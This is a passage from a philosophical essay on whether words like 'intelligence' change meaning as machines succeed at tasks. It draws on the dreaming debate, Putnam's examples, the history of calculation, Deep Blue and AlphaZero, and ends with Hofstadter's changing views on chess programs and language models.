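This contrast is real, but a sentence can move from one side of it to the other over time. If Gonçalves is right about the dictionaries of 1950, "a machine thinks" sounded to many people at the time like "a three-year-old is an adult". By 1997, commentators understood the claim that Deep Blue was intelligent well enough to argue over it. Grice and Strawson also concede that in parts of science it may be pointless to ask whether a change was conceptual.

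### What would you have said beforehand?

Quine's defenders can still ask for a principled way to sort the cases. Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, proposes to ask what a speaker would have said before the evidence came in, on the supposition that it would turn out as it did. Write cr₁(S) for a person's initial confidence in a sentence S, cr₁(S | E) for their confidence in S on the supposition that E is true, and cr₂(S) for their confidence once they have learned E and nothing else relevant. If the person is fully rational and S keeps the same content, then

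cr₂(S) = cr₁(S | E)

Let S be "champion chess requires intelligence", and let E be the news that a machine that can only play chess has beaten the champion by fast search. Suppose two spectators, Anna and Ben, are 90 per cent confident of S before the match and 5 per cent confident after learning E. Before the match, Anna would have said that if such a machine ever won, she had been wrong about chess, so her cr₁(S | E) was already 5 per cent. She has changed her mind about chess without changing what she means by "intelligence". Ben would have said that any machine that won must be intelligent, so his cr₁(S | E) was 90 per cent. His drop to 5 per cent breaks the rule that his confidence in S after learning E should equal his earlier cr₁(S | E). Either he reasoned badly at some point, or the sentence no longer means what it did.

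The test doesn't work for people who had no settled answer beforehand, and there may have been many of them. Shannon predicted only that people would face a choice, and we can't tell from Hofstadter's speculation about champion programs what he would have said about one without general intelligence. Chalmers also recognizes that the words in E need fixed meanings, so the test cannot establish from scratch that all of a speaker's words have kept their meanings.

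### The dispute over dreaming

Sleep research gave philosophers a real case to argue about. In 1953 Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman reported that sleepers' eyes sometimes make rapid, jerky movements. According to Psychiatric News' *’53 REM Discovery Launched Study Of Sleep Disorders, Treatment*, they questioned ten people during 27 of these episodes and heard 20 dream reports. In 23 interviews when their eyes had been still, the same people remembered no dream 19 times. Eye movements therefore looked like an outward sign of dreaming.

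Researchers soon began to trust the sign over sleepers' own reports. Goodenough, Shapiro and colleagues (1959) recorded the eye movements and brain waves of people who said they habitually dreamed and people who said they did not. They concluded that the groups differed in how well they recalled dreams, not in how often they had them. On this view, someone who sincerely says "I never dream" is mistaken.

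The American philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in his book *Dreaming*, also from 1959, that research of this kind is no longer about dreams. In the basic sense of the word, he wrote, the criterion of someone's having had a dream is that "upon awaking he tells a dream". Following the account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming*, we can set out his argument like this:

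1. The meaning of "dream" depends on the criterion by which speakers settle whether someone has dreamt.
2. The only such criterion is that the person wakes with the impression of having dreamt and tells the dream.
3. Researchers who say that someone dreamt, although he woke with nothing to tell, are using eye movements or brain waves as their criterion.
4. A word that speakers apply by a new criterion expresses a new concept.
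5. So these researchers have a new concept, and their findings are not about dreams.

Malcolm accepted some startling consequences of his view. He thought it made no sense to ask when in the night a dream occurred, because the ordinary practice of telling dreams provides no way to answer. He also said that a sleeper who dreamt of thunder during a storm could not have been sound asleep.

Hilary Putnam replied in 1962 with an example from medicine. He did not need to show that eye movements are a good test for dreams, only that researchers can adopt a new test without changing the subject:

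1. Doctors recognize multiple sclerosis by a group of symptoms, although patients usually lack some of them and other diseases look similar.
2. Suppose doctors discover that a certain virus causes the clear cases, and start testing for the virus. They will now say that some people with the symptoms never had the disease.
3. If a new criterion always brought a new concept, these doctors would no longer be talking about multiple sclerosis.
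4. But they are still talking about it, and they know more about it than before.
5. So a new criterion does not always bring a new concept, and sleep researchers may have found a better test for the same thing.

Putnam's example refutes Malcolm's fourth premise as a general principle. Malcolm's second premise is also doubtful, since people use many kinds of evidence for dreams. In *Dreaming*, a thesis with the same title as Malcolm's book, Dearden (1971) asks what dreaming must be like if all these kinds of evidence can be evidence for it, and concludes that a dream is an occurrence we can date.

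The later history of the research also supports Putnam. Domhoff (2005) reports that Mark Solms concluded from work with brain-injured patients that people can dream without rapid-eye-movement sleep. If researchers in the 1950s had made eye movements the criterion of a new concept, "dreaming without eye movements" would be a contradiction, like "adult three-year-old". Sleep researchers instead treated it as a claim to investigate and went on collecting dream reports as evidence. If they had declared that no report could count against the recordings, Malcolm's charge would have been fair.

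### The same two arguments about intelligence

Both arguments also apply to machines. In Malcolm's version, the criterion of intelligence is the one people have always used to judge each other, sensible talk and success at hard problems. A critic who calls a fluent machine unintelligent because it works by predicting tokens is using a different criterion, and therefore a different concept, so the critic has not denied what the machine's admirers claim. This is a precise version of the charge of moving the goalposts, and it would apply to Block as much as to Vannacci.

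In Putnam's version, sensible talk and solved problems are symptoms of intelligence. Symptoms can have more than one cause, so someone who finds out how a machine produces them can say that it has the symptoms but isn't intelligent, without changing the meaning of the word. The story of Jones and the two grandmasters shows that we already reason this way. The same argument can favour machines, because a better test might reveal intelligence in something that shows few of the usual symptoms.

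But Putnam's doctors can point to a virus, and neither Block nor Vannacci can point to anything comparable. Until someone identifies the underlying condition, Putnam's argument shows only that the critics could be correcting a diagnosis.

### Revising a definition without changing the subject

Malcolm might answer that diseases are a special case, because doctors never thought that the symptoms defined multiple sclerosis. Putnam had another example from 1962 in which scientists did treat a formula as a definition. Physicists took the kinetic energy of a body, the energy it has because it is moving, to be ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. Einstein's theory of relativity replaced this with

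mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) = ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …

where c is the speed of light. For a car on a motorway, the extra terms change the answer by less than one part in 10¹³. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, the new formula gives about 3.2 times the old value. Physicists concluded that the old formula had been slightly wrong about kinetic energy all along, and nobody supposed that Einstein had changed the subject.

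Putnam explained this by pointing out that "kinetic energy" occurs in many laws, including those about the work needed to speed up a body and the conservation of energy. If physicists revise one law, the others still tie the term to the same quantity. But being an unmarried man is the only thing that makes someone a bachelor, so if speakers dropped that condition, nothing else would fix the word's meaning. Putnam therefore rejected Quine's claim that there are no analytic truths, but agreed that they matter little in science.

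"Intelligence" is more like "kinetic energy" than "bachelor", because many expectations fix its meaning. We expect intelligent people to learn quickly, reason well, cope with unfamiliar problems and do well at school, so we can drop the claim about chess and still be talking about the same thing. But suppose there are twenty such expectations, and each surprising machine success removes one. No single loss changes the word's meaning, because the remaining expectations preserve it. Yet after eighteen successes the word may well mean something else, although nobody could say which success changed it. Someone could therefore defend every step in the AI effect as an honest discovery and still end up with a new concept.

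### Does intelligence have a hidden nature?

This could not happen if something other than our expectations determined what the word refers to. In the 1970s Putnam and Saul Kripke argued that words like "water" and "gold" work this way. Speakers apply "water" to samples, such as the stuff in lakes and rain, and intend it to cover whatever has the same underlying nature. Being clear and drinkable helps people identify water but does not define it. When chemists found that the samples consist of H₂O, they discovered what the word had referred to all along.

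Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, XYZ. He argued that this liquid is not water, and that a traveller from 1750 who called it water would be wrong, though no chemist of the time could have corrected him. Chalmers adds that if our own lakes had turned out to contain XYZ, we would have concluded that "water" refers to XYZ. Speakers are therefore prepared for either discovery about our lakes, and neither would change what they mean by "water" in the sense Chalmers's test measures.

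If "intelligence" works like this, the samples are clever people, and perhaps clever animals, and researchers could discover what they have in common. It might be something abstract that a machine could share, such as efficient learning, and Chollet's definition might then be true of the ordinary concept as well as useful. It might instead be a feature of brains, in which case no digital computer is intelligent, however well it performs, and neither are Block's Martians. Many people would doubt that the word refers to a feature of brains rather than accept that the Martians aren't intelligent. Or the samples may have no single nature, as happened with "jade", which turned out to cover two different minerals. People kept using the word for both.

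The general factor in human test scores is the best evidence for a shared nature, but it is evidence only about people. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "intelligence" does not work like "mass" and "charge" in physics, because people keep revising its meaning in light of new machines. Nguyen suggests separate words for separate facets would make the debates more precise. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton considers language models intelligent, while Yann LeCun has said current systems are not even as smart as a household cat. Nguyen thinks the two men have different facets in mind.

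Physicists revised the formula for kinetic energy, so frequent revision alone does not set "intelligence" apart from the terms of physics. The physicists still meant the same quantity after the revision because well-tested laws determined which quantity that was. The rough expectations that surround "intelligence" do less to determine what the word means.

The common nature need not be physical. In an example Jackman discusses, the philosopher Sally Haslanger argues that our practice with the word "parent" may track something like a primary caregiver, even though we tend to assume the word means an immediate progenitor. Pointing this out, she argues, reveals a meaning the word already has. "Intelligent" might likewise track a role, such as being someone whose judgement others can rely on in a new situation. A machine that filled this role could then count as intelligent, whatever its mechanism.

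### Words that nobody has finished defining

All these possibilities assume that past usage, together with the facts, already determines what the word applies to. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that for most everyday words it does not, because they have what he called *open texture*. Unlike a vague word such as "heap", which is hard to apply even in familiar cases, a word with open texture may be easy to apply for centuries, until something turns up that nobody foresaw. He imagined a creature that is like a cat in every respect, except that it grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. We have no rule for whether to call it a cat because we never needed one. Similarly, until the twentieth century, anyone who could play good chess could also hold a conversation and recognize a chess piece, so nobody had to decide which of these abilities made a player intelligent.

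The philosopher Mark Wilson showed in 1982 how a community can settle such a case without noticing that it has decided anything. He imagined isolated islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. If they first see one in flight, they call it a "bird" and feel that they are applying their old word. If they first find it crashed in the jungle with its crew camped around it, they do not call it a bird, and are more likely to call it a house. The aeroplane and the islanders' earlier use of "bird" are the same in both stories, so nothing in that earlier use made one answer right.

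The first encounter has lasting effects because each verdict becomes a precedent for the next. In a toy model of this, things are placed on a scale where a clock, which nobody calls intelligent, is at 0 and a person is at 10. A chess machine is at 4 and a machine that converses is at 6. People classify each new thing the same way as the nearest settled case.

| Order of arrival | First verdict | Second verdict |
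|---|---|---|
| Chess machine first | The chess machine is nearer the clock (4 away) than the person (6), so it is not intelligent | The conversing machine is nearer the chess machine (2) than the person (4), so it is not intelligent |
| Conversing machine first | The conversing machine is nearer the person (4) than the clock (6), so it is intelligent | The chess machine is nearer the conversing machine (2) than the clock (4), so it is intelligent |

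Both communities followed the same rule and end up knowing the same facts, but they disagree about both machines. In reality, chess came first. If fluent conversation had come first, people might now describe Deep Blue as a narrow but real intelligence. The single scale is a simplification that Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reject, but with any number of dimensions, each verdict can change what people compare the next case with.

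If birds share a hidden nature, discovering it could correct for the order in which the islanders met new cases. Islanders who later learned about feathers and ancestry might conclude that aeroplanes had never been birds. If there is no hidden nature, it is unclear whether either community has made a mistake. Jackman describes a view called *temporal externalism*, on which later usage helps determine what speakers mean now wherever present usage leaves it open. On this view, each group of islanders is right to say that it is using "bird" as it always did. A drawback is that the truth of a sentence from 1950, such as "no machine will ever think", could depend on which machines later speakers happened to meet first.

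### Urea and chimpanzee tools

In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler heated the salt ammonium cyanate and obtained urea, which chemists knew from urine. At the time, "organic" described the substances of living things, and many chemists believed that only living things could make them. In the popular story, this one experiment refuted that belief and also *vitalism*, the doctrine that life depends on a special force.

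Historians have doubted the story at least since 1944, when Douglas McKie called it a chemical legend. Wöhler's cyanate came from animal materials, and he realized that a vitalist could object to that. Chemists were more interested in his finding that two different substances can contain the same elements in the same proportions. Belief in a vital force faded over decades as chemists made more compounds, including acetic acid, which Hermann Kolbe prepared from inorganic materials in 1845.

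The story also treats two changes as one. When chemists gave up the belief that only living things can make organic substances, they revised a theory. They could check that the urea in Wöhler's flask was the same substance as the urea in urine. Around the middle of the nineteenth century, they also began to define organic chemistry as the chemistry of carbon compounds, which changed the meaning of "organic". Teflon is organic in the new sense, although no living thing makes it. It does not refute a chemist of 1820 who said that all organic substances come from living things. Urea has a hidden nature, its molecular structure, but chemists did not find one for "organic". They chose carbon because it made a more useful category, much as Carnap recommends.

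We can recognize a machine's proof or chess game whatever produced it, just as we can recognize Wöhler's urea, but "intelligent" may be more like "organic". Critics of language models can raise an objection like the vitalist's about the animal materials, that the intelligence in the models' output came from the human writing they learned from. This is a claim about the source of the intelligence and doesn't redefine the word. A machine that did as well without human writing would be evidence against it, as Kolbe's acetic acid was evidence against vitalism.

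In 1960 Jane Goodall saw a chimpanzee in what is now Tanzania strip the leaves from a twig and use it to fish termites out of their mound. The palaeoanthropologist Louis Leakey, who had sent her there, replied that scientists must now redefine "tool", redefine "man" or accept chimpanzees as human. A narrower definition of "tool" might have required the maker to have a design in mind, but chimpanzees would soon have met that definition too. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* cites observations of chimpanzees improving a tool step by step until it has the right form, sometimes before they use it.

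Like Shannon's choice about chess, Leakey's list omits the possibility that people had been wrong. If "only humans make tools" was a belief about humans, Goodall showed that it was false, and nobody had to redefine anything. But some anthropologists had used toolmaking as a working definition to decide which fossils were human, and for them Leakey's list was about right. The same sentence can be a belief for one person and a definition for another. Everyone else could recognize humans by anatomy and ancestry, so losing toolmaking as a criterion hardly mattered to them, but nobody has an equally independent way to recognize intelligence in a machine.

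### Signs of each kind of change

One sign that people have changed a belief, rather than the meaning of a word, is that their old disputes are still about the same question. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient has multiple sclerosis, the virus test can show that one of them was right. Sawyer distinguishes shifts of meaning that change the subject matter from shifts that do not, and mentions that "meat" once meant food in general. When the word narrowed, this did not settle any earlier argument about whether bread was meat. Suppose someone now replies to what Kasparov said in 1996 by announcing that intelligence requires breadth. Kasparov could answer that he had admired one move and had said nothing about breadth. Unless he would accept that breadth bears on what he meant, the announcement does not settle the old dispute.

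Another sign is whether speakers say they were wrong before. Hofstadter did when he said he used to think chess required thought. The columnist who reserved "intelligence" for creatures that understand what they are doing had no error to admit. The absence of an admission is weaker evidence than an admission, because Wilson's islanders would admit no error and would also fail to notice that they had extended their word.

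Finally, we can ask whether the old criterion still counts as evidence. Dream reports still do, even for researchers who overrule some of them. Skill at chess is still evidence that a person can learn and plan, but no longer that a machine can. A change of belief explains this difference well, because Deep Blue showed that a machine can play well without the wider abilities that people need to learn the game. If someone denied that chess skill is evidence of anything even in people, a change of meaning would be more likely. This sign can mislead, however, because an old criterion can remain good evidence after a word changes its meaning, as coming from a living thing does for "organic" substances.

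When the signs conflict, the parties can restate their beliefs without the words "intelligence" and "thinking" and see whether they still disagree. Hofstadter and McDermott would have had little left to argue about. An engineer who had bet in 1996 that fast search would never beat Kasparov could not have avoided admitting a mistake so easily, because that prediction uses neither word.

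## When a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence: calculation and chess

Arithmetic stopped counting as a sign of intelligence about a century before chess did. Machines now do both tasks that clever people used to do. The evidence about chess came from a machine, but most of the evidence about calculation came from watching people calculate, and much of it came before anyone could buy a reliable calculating machine.

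### Calculation became mechanical before machines did it

Gigerenzer (2015), in *Computers*, writes that Enlightenment thinkers of the eighteenth century saw proficient calculation as the essence of intelligence and even of moral feeling. Philosophers such as Condillac and Condorcet thought that a healthy mind breaks its ideas into their smallest parts and recombines them. Condorcet even calculated how sure a just society should be before it convicts someone. Daston (2007) opens *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment* with his answer, 0.999993, or about one wrongful conviction in 143,000. Lorraine Daston, a historian of science, also recalls stories about the mathematicians Euler, Gauss and Ampère, whose childhood feats of mental arithmetic seemed to be early signs of genius. Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, gives the fullest account of how this view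 of calculation changed.

These thinkers admired calculation as a kind of reasoning, but they did not admire every way of getting a sum right. Condorcet advised against learning multiplication tables by rote because that would be merely mechanical, Daston says in *Historicizing the Self-Evident*, an interview with Gross (2020). Leibniz, who designed a calculating machine in the seventeenth century, had already objected to excellent men wasting their time on work that a peasant could do with such a machine, according to Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation*. So some people doubted from the start that calculation showed intelligence, at least for routine sums.

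In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to calculate some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. He had read Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker repeats one small step, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. A few distinguished mathematicians, including Adrien Legendre, chose the formulas. Seven or eight people trained in algebra turned the formulas into numbers and instructions. Seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did the rest. (Legend has it that many were hairdressers and cooks whose noble employers had fled or gone to the guillotine.)

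The scheme relied on the *method of differences*. The gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 more than the last. Adding 2 to 9 gives the next gap, 11, and adding 11 to 25 gives the next square, 36, without any multiplication. Logarithms do not follow such a rule exactly, but over a short stretch of the table, a rule that uses enough levels of differences (gaps, gaps between gaps, and so on) matches them as closely as the table-maker needs. The workers therefore only had to add and subtract. They did about a thousand sums a day, in duplicate to catch mistakes.

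The workers used quill pens rather than machines, but Prony described their methods as "purely mechanical". He also reported that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers of the most limited intelligence, who led "an automatic existence, so to speak". This remark is weak evidence, since it is an employer's impression and nobody had tested the workers' intelligence. The finished tables are better evidence, because they show that people with little mathematics can do nearly all the labour of computing logarithms. But the project still needed Legendre, and the cleverness in the results came from someone other than the workers, as with Jones and his two grandmasters.

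In 1822 the English mathematician Charles Babbage suggested that machinery could replace the workers in Prony's bottom tier, leaving people only to copy down its figures. In 1832 he wrote that what those workers did "may almost be termed mechanical". Since they were so reliable while understanding so little, a machine with no understanding might do as well. Babbage designed his Difference Engine to add and subtract by the method of differences, but he never completed it.

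People called calculation mechanical long before useful calculating machines arrived. The French businessman Thomas de Colmar invented the first calculating machine sturdy enough to sell, the Arithmometer, in 1820, but few offices used one until the 1870s. The British Nautical Almanac, which published astronomical tables for navigators, began using calculating machines only around 1930. So for most of the nineteenth century, people who called calculation mechanical were talking about the workers and how employers organized them.

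In *Automatic Computation*, Swade begins the story of Babbage's engine in 1821 rather than with Prony's workshop. Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were comparing two sets of astronomical calculations, and the discrepancies made Babbage wish that steam had done the work. Swade also argues that Babbage was more interested in the new mathematics the engines might make possible than in error-free tables. If so, Prony's workshop may have helped Babbage argue for the engine more than it helped him think of it. Prony had still organized his workers a generation before the meeting with Herschel.

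By the end of the nineteenth century, brilliant calculators had lost their reputation too, and performed as variety acts. In the 1890s the French psychologist Alfred Binet tested two of them, and compared one with four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store who were used to adding up prices in their heads. The best cashier beat the calculator at multiplying by small numbers, but the calculator beat all four on problems with more digits. Binet attributed the prodigies' talent to memory and attention, and thought them otherwise unremarkable or even backward. Other psychologists and mathematicians pointed out that great mathematicians were seldom fast calculators, and fast calculators were even more rarely great mathematicians. When Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first intelligence test in 1905, they left calculation out, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on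 mind as computer*.

Binet's findings bear on the bridge claim more directly than Prony's did. If superb calculation required high general ability, nobody could calculate superbly without it, but Binet thought he had met two people who did. His sample was tiny, and he supplemented it with anecdotes from earlier writers. Still, anyone who gave up the claim because of his findings was changing a belief about a task and didn't need a new meaning for "intelligence".

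The further idea that calculation is mindless had much less support. In 1837 the Nautical Almanac's human computers refused an extra hour of work, protesting that their regular hours were already "more than sufficient for the oppressive and tedious application of the mind". Machines did not end the strain, as psychologists found in 1931 when they studied women who operated calculating machines for a French railway. Each calculation took sixteen steps, and the psychologists concluded that nobody could keep up the necessary attention for long without rest. Psychologists of the period regarded willed attention to dull work as the highest expression of consciousness, so by their standards the operators' work was impressive.

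Hardly anyone drew that conclusion. Offices had given the work first to schoolboys and then to women because both were cheap, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe calculation as passing from "great men" to a group that had little prestige because of sexism. The lower regard for arithmetic therefore partly reflected a judgement about the people who did it, rather than a discovery about arithmetic itself. By the middle of the twentieth century, fast arithmetic even suggested that the calculator was not human. Turing thought arithmetic would immediately expose a person pretending to be a computer, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein illustrate this with a request for the square root of 365,364,363.

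### Did calculating machines suggest thinking machines?

Daston argues that seeing machines do arithmetic made people less ready to believe in intelligent machines. In the observatories and insurance offices that used the machines, human calculators came to seem more mechanical, and the machines gained no reputation for intelligence. Making calculation mechanical was a long way from making intelligence mechanical, because people would first have had to believe that intelligence is a form of calculation. The machines made this harder to believe by lowering the prestige of calculation.

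In terms of the triad about Deep Blue, people accepted that a machine could calculate, still denied that it was intelligent, and dropped the claim that calculating takes intelligence. The historian Matthew Jones reached a similar conclusion about calculating machines from Pascal to Babbage. Daston (2018), reviewing his book, notes that he disagrees with almost all histories of computers on this point. But Jones also finds that some inventors, such as Charles Stanhope, toyed with the idea that a calculating machine embodies thought.

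In *Charles Babbage and the Emergence of Automated Reason*, Bullock gives Babbage's engines a larger role, crediting them with prompting some of the first discussions of machine intelligence. He relies on historians' research and says he is not a historian himself. In the 1830s Babbage used a working part of the Difference Engine to surprise his guests. It could count up by one for any length of time, then jump to a different series without anyone touching it or changing its program. Babbage used this demonstration to argue that an apparent miracle might likewise follow from a law of nature that nobody had yet grasped.

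Most of the people in Bullock's account still refused to conclude that a machine that could calculate could also think. The Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea accepted that Babbage's later Analytical Engine could calculate, but thought it could not reason unless someone could put the rules of reasoning into algebra. George Boole and John Venn did much of that work within half a century. The economist Stanley Jevons then designed a "logical piano" to draw conclusions from premises, but found no way to mechanize choosing which terms could replace which. Alfred Marshall, another economist, went furthest. In a paper from the late 1860s, he imagined a machine that made slightly varied copies of itself, with the best adapted copies surviving longest.

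Bullock and Daston can both be right, because Bullock describes a small circle of theorists and Daston describes the workplaces where people used the machines. Arithmetic alone did not persuade Jevons and Marshall, who also had a theory that made reasoning look like something a machine could do. *An introduction to the history of AI* takes a broader approach than either Bullock or Daston, treating AI as part of longer histories of industrialization and management. On that approach, Prony's workshop matters because of how it organized people, regardless of what anyone concluded about machines.

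The belief that thinking is a form of computation became common only after electronic computers did. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, people first equated intelligence with calculation, then saw the two as opposites, then equated them again. By then, "computation" covered operations on any symbols, not only numbers. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell first tried out their theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist, before they had it working on a computer. Simon's wife, children and students each carried out one part of the program, much as Prony's workers had each done one part of the work of calculating a logarithm.

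### What people expected from a chess machine

Simon and Newell also held the boldest hopes about chess. In a 1957 talk, Simon forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1958 he and Newell wrote with their colleague Cliff Shaw that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, finds that Simon was still using these words in 1973.

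The hope depended on the belief that a program would have to play as human experts do in order to win. Simon wanted to extract expert players' rules of thumb and teach them to a computer, so that a champion program would also explain how champions think. A win by some quite different method would show only that the method works. Simon came to accept that there was more than one way to play well. *The game of chess* (Simon and Schaeffer, 1992) says in its abstract that good play might come from a great deal of computation on a few variations or a little computation on each of very many. For anyone who already believed this, Deep Blue's victory five years later was no reason to revise the concept of intelligence.

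By then the field had settled on the second approach. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists had used to work out much of heredity. Ensmenger writes that computers got much better at chess, "but increasingly no one much cared". He argues that the techniques best suited to winning computer tournaments drew researchers away from more general ones.

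John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, made the same complaint in a 1997 review in Science. He compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would have been some science, he wrote, but mainly "very fast fruit flies". He also wanted tournaments to severely limit computation, so that programmers would have to find better ideas. A contest that rewards only winning will tend to produce the narrowest method that wins, so Deep Blue's success with a narrow method does not show that a broader one would have failed.

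### How Deep Blue won

A program like Deep Blue lists the legal moves in the current position, then the replies to each, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of each line for things like material and king safety. Then it works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move. This procedure is called *minimax*.

A typical position has about 38 legal moves, so looking twelve moves ahead, six for each side, means scoring 38¹², or about 9 × 10¹⁸, positions. At 200 million positions a second, that would take about 1,400 years. With *alpha-beta pruning*, the program abandons a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined. If it happens to examine the best moves first, it needs to score only about 2 × 38⁶, or 6 × 10⁹, positions. That takes thirty seconds, and the program still finds a move as good as the full search would.

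The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 480 chips built specially for chess and could examine up to about 200 million positions a second. It scored positions using some 8,000 features. It also had a library of openings that grandmasters had helped prepare, and tables of perfect play for endings with few pieces. In its May 1997 match against Kasparov, Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue won the second. They drew the next three, and Deep Blue won the last game to take the match 3½ to 2½.

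Deep Blue won by only one point in six games, and Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that analysts later thought he could have drawn. That left room for doubt about whether search could beat a champion, but in 2006 Deep Fritz, a program running on an ordinary desktop computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4 to 2.

In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. His prediction seems to have rested on a belief much like Simon's about the method that strong chess requires. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he discussed the work of the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found in the 1940s that masters look little further ahead than weaker players but see the board in larger meaningful patterns. If strong chess comes from perceiving patterns, and perceiving patterns is central to thought in general, a champion program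 would need general intelligence.

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before a computer had beaten the world champion in a match. In early 1996, just after Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov by 4 to 2, he said he now realized that chess did not require thought. Deep Blue had won only one game, but it had come close enough to the champion to change his mind, and it had done so without perceiving patterns as people do. In 2013 he told The Atlantic that Deep Blue's success revealed nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

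### Could do nothing else, or too well understood?

The best reason to say that chess does not need general ability is that Deep Blue played champion chess and could do nothing else. This reasoning follows the triad, with "general ability" in place of "intelligence", and it needs evidence from outside chess that Deep Blue had no general ability. There was plenty of such evidence, since Deep Blue could not have played draughts without a new program, let alone discussed poetry. One such machine is enough to refute the claim that anything able to play champion chess must have general ability.

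Another reason people often gave was that they knew how the machine worked. When a journalist asked the Deep Blue programmer Joe Hoane how much of his work went into imitating human thought, he replied that it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way". He said the machine played through sheer speed of calculation. This shows that Deep Blue did not play as people do, but not that it lacked general ability, because people might also come to understand how a broadly capable machine works.

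The two reasons for denying that Deep Blue was intelligent apply differently to AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind announced in 2017. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its builders had not programmed in any chess strategy and could not simply inspect the system to see what it had learned. Someone who denied that Deep Blue was intelligent because its workings were plain should have been more hesitant about AlphaZero. Someone who denied it because Deep Blue was narrow would ask what else AlphaZero could do. The learning method was somewhat general, since it also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that played chess could not play the others.

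Deep Blue's narrowness also doesn't settle whether a system that can search very little would need general ability to play champion chess. McCarthy's proposed limits on computation would have tested this. AlphaZero examined roughly 60,000 positions a second, far fewer than Deep Blue. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind reported a network that reached grandmaster strength in fast games against people without searching ahead at all. But they had trained it on ten million games whose moves a conventional chess program had already evaluated, so much of the searching was done beforehand. No narrow machine has yet played champion chess with as little search and practice as a human champion, so the claim that this would take general ability has not been refuted.

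### What chess requires and what people use to play it

People may well use general ability to play chess even though a machine can do without it. "Chess requires general ability" can mean at least three things:

- Nothing can play champion chess without general ability.
- No human being can become a champion without it.
- Human champions draw on it while they play.

Deep Blue refutes only the first. One could object that people never meant the first, and that chess never had a single set of requirements for all players, human and mechanical. The objection is partly right. Every method must keep track of the pieces and choose good moves, but the methods share little else. Whether a player needs deep search, a memory for patterns or a talent for learning depends on what kind of player it is and what resources it has.

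Newell made a related point about AI in general in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, where he called the list of tasks that programs had performed "almost orthogonal" to the list of functions an intelligent system needs, such as recognizing things and acquiring knowledge. Success at a task therefore does not show which of these functions a program has. McCarthy, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, thought that chess programs captured some human abilities but depended on the limited effective branching of the game's tree of moves. Search alone will not get as far on problems that branch much more widely.

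But the objection does not justify forecasts based on the claim. Simon and Hofstadter used the claim to draw conclusions about machines, so it had to be true of machines. If they had claimed only that human champions use general ability, they could not have inferred from it what a champion program would be like.

The evidence on whether chess skill reflects general intelligence in human players is mixed. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players chess positions for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. A master did far better than weaker players when the positions came from real games, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Much of a master's skill is therefore knowledge of chess rather than better general memory.

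In 2016 Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences in skill. The correlation was stronger among unranked players (about 0.32) than among ranked ones (about 0.14). General ability may matter most while people are learning the game and less once they have built up knowledge of it. The pattern could also arise because ranked players differ less in general ability, which would weaken the correlation.

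Chess skill is thus a weaker sign of general ability in people than its reputation suggests, though still a sign. It has also kept its reputation better than mental arithmetic has. Binet and his contemporaries had pointed to people who calculated brilliantly but were otherwise unremarkable, so the link between calculation and general ability seemed to fail even among people. Deep Blue gave no such evidence about chess players.

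### Hofstadter and language models

Hofstadter responded differently when machines began to write fluently. In a June 2022 article in The Economist, he described nonsensical questions that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. When they asked for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, GPT-3 gave a time. Hofstadter took such answers as evidence that it wrote fluently without understanding.

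About a year later he said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, and that he found this traumatic. He listed the successes that had worn them down, from Deep Blue's victory through Go and translation to machines that answered hard questions and wrote poetry. He had long held that deep thought depends on loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself. It astonished him that something like deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. (A language model does have a loop of a sort, since each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next.)

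With chess, Hofstadter had kept his theory of thinking, denied that the machine thought, and given up the bridge claim. With language, he was more inclined to keep the bridge claim, credit the machine with something like thought, and doubt his theory. He could have said again that the task had turned out not to require thought. But his best reason for saying so about chess was that the machine could do nothing else, and that reason doesn't apply to a system that translates, answers questions and writes verse. How much this breadth should count is a question of probabilities, which Hofstadter did not try to estimate. He was still critical of such systems. In July 2023 he wrote in The Atlantic that an essay GPT-4 had produced in his voice, explaining why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, sounded nothing like him.

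## When the achievement itself is redefined: mathematical proof

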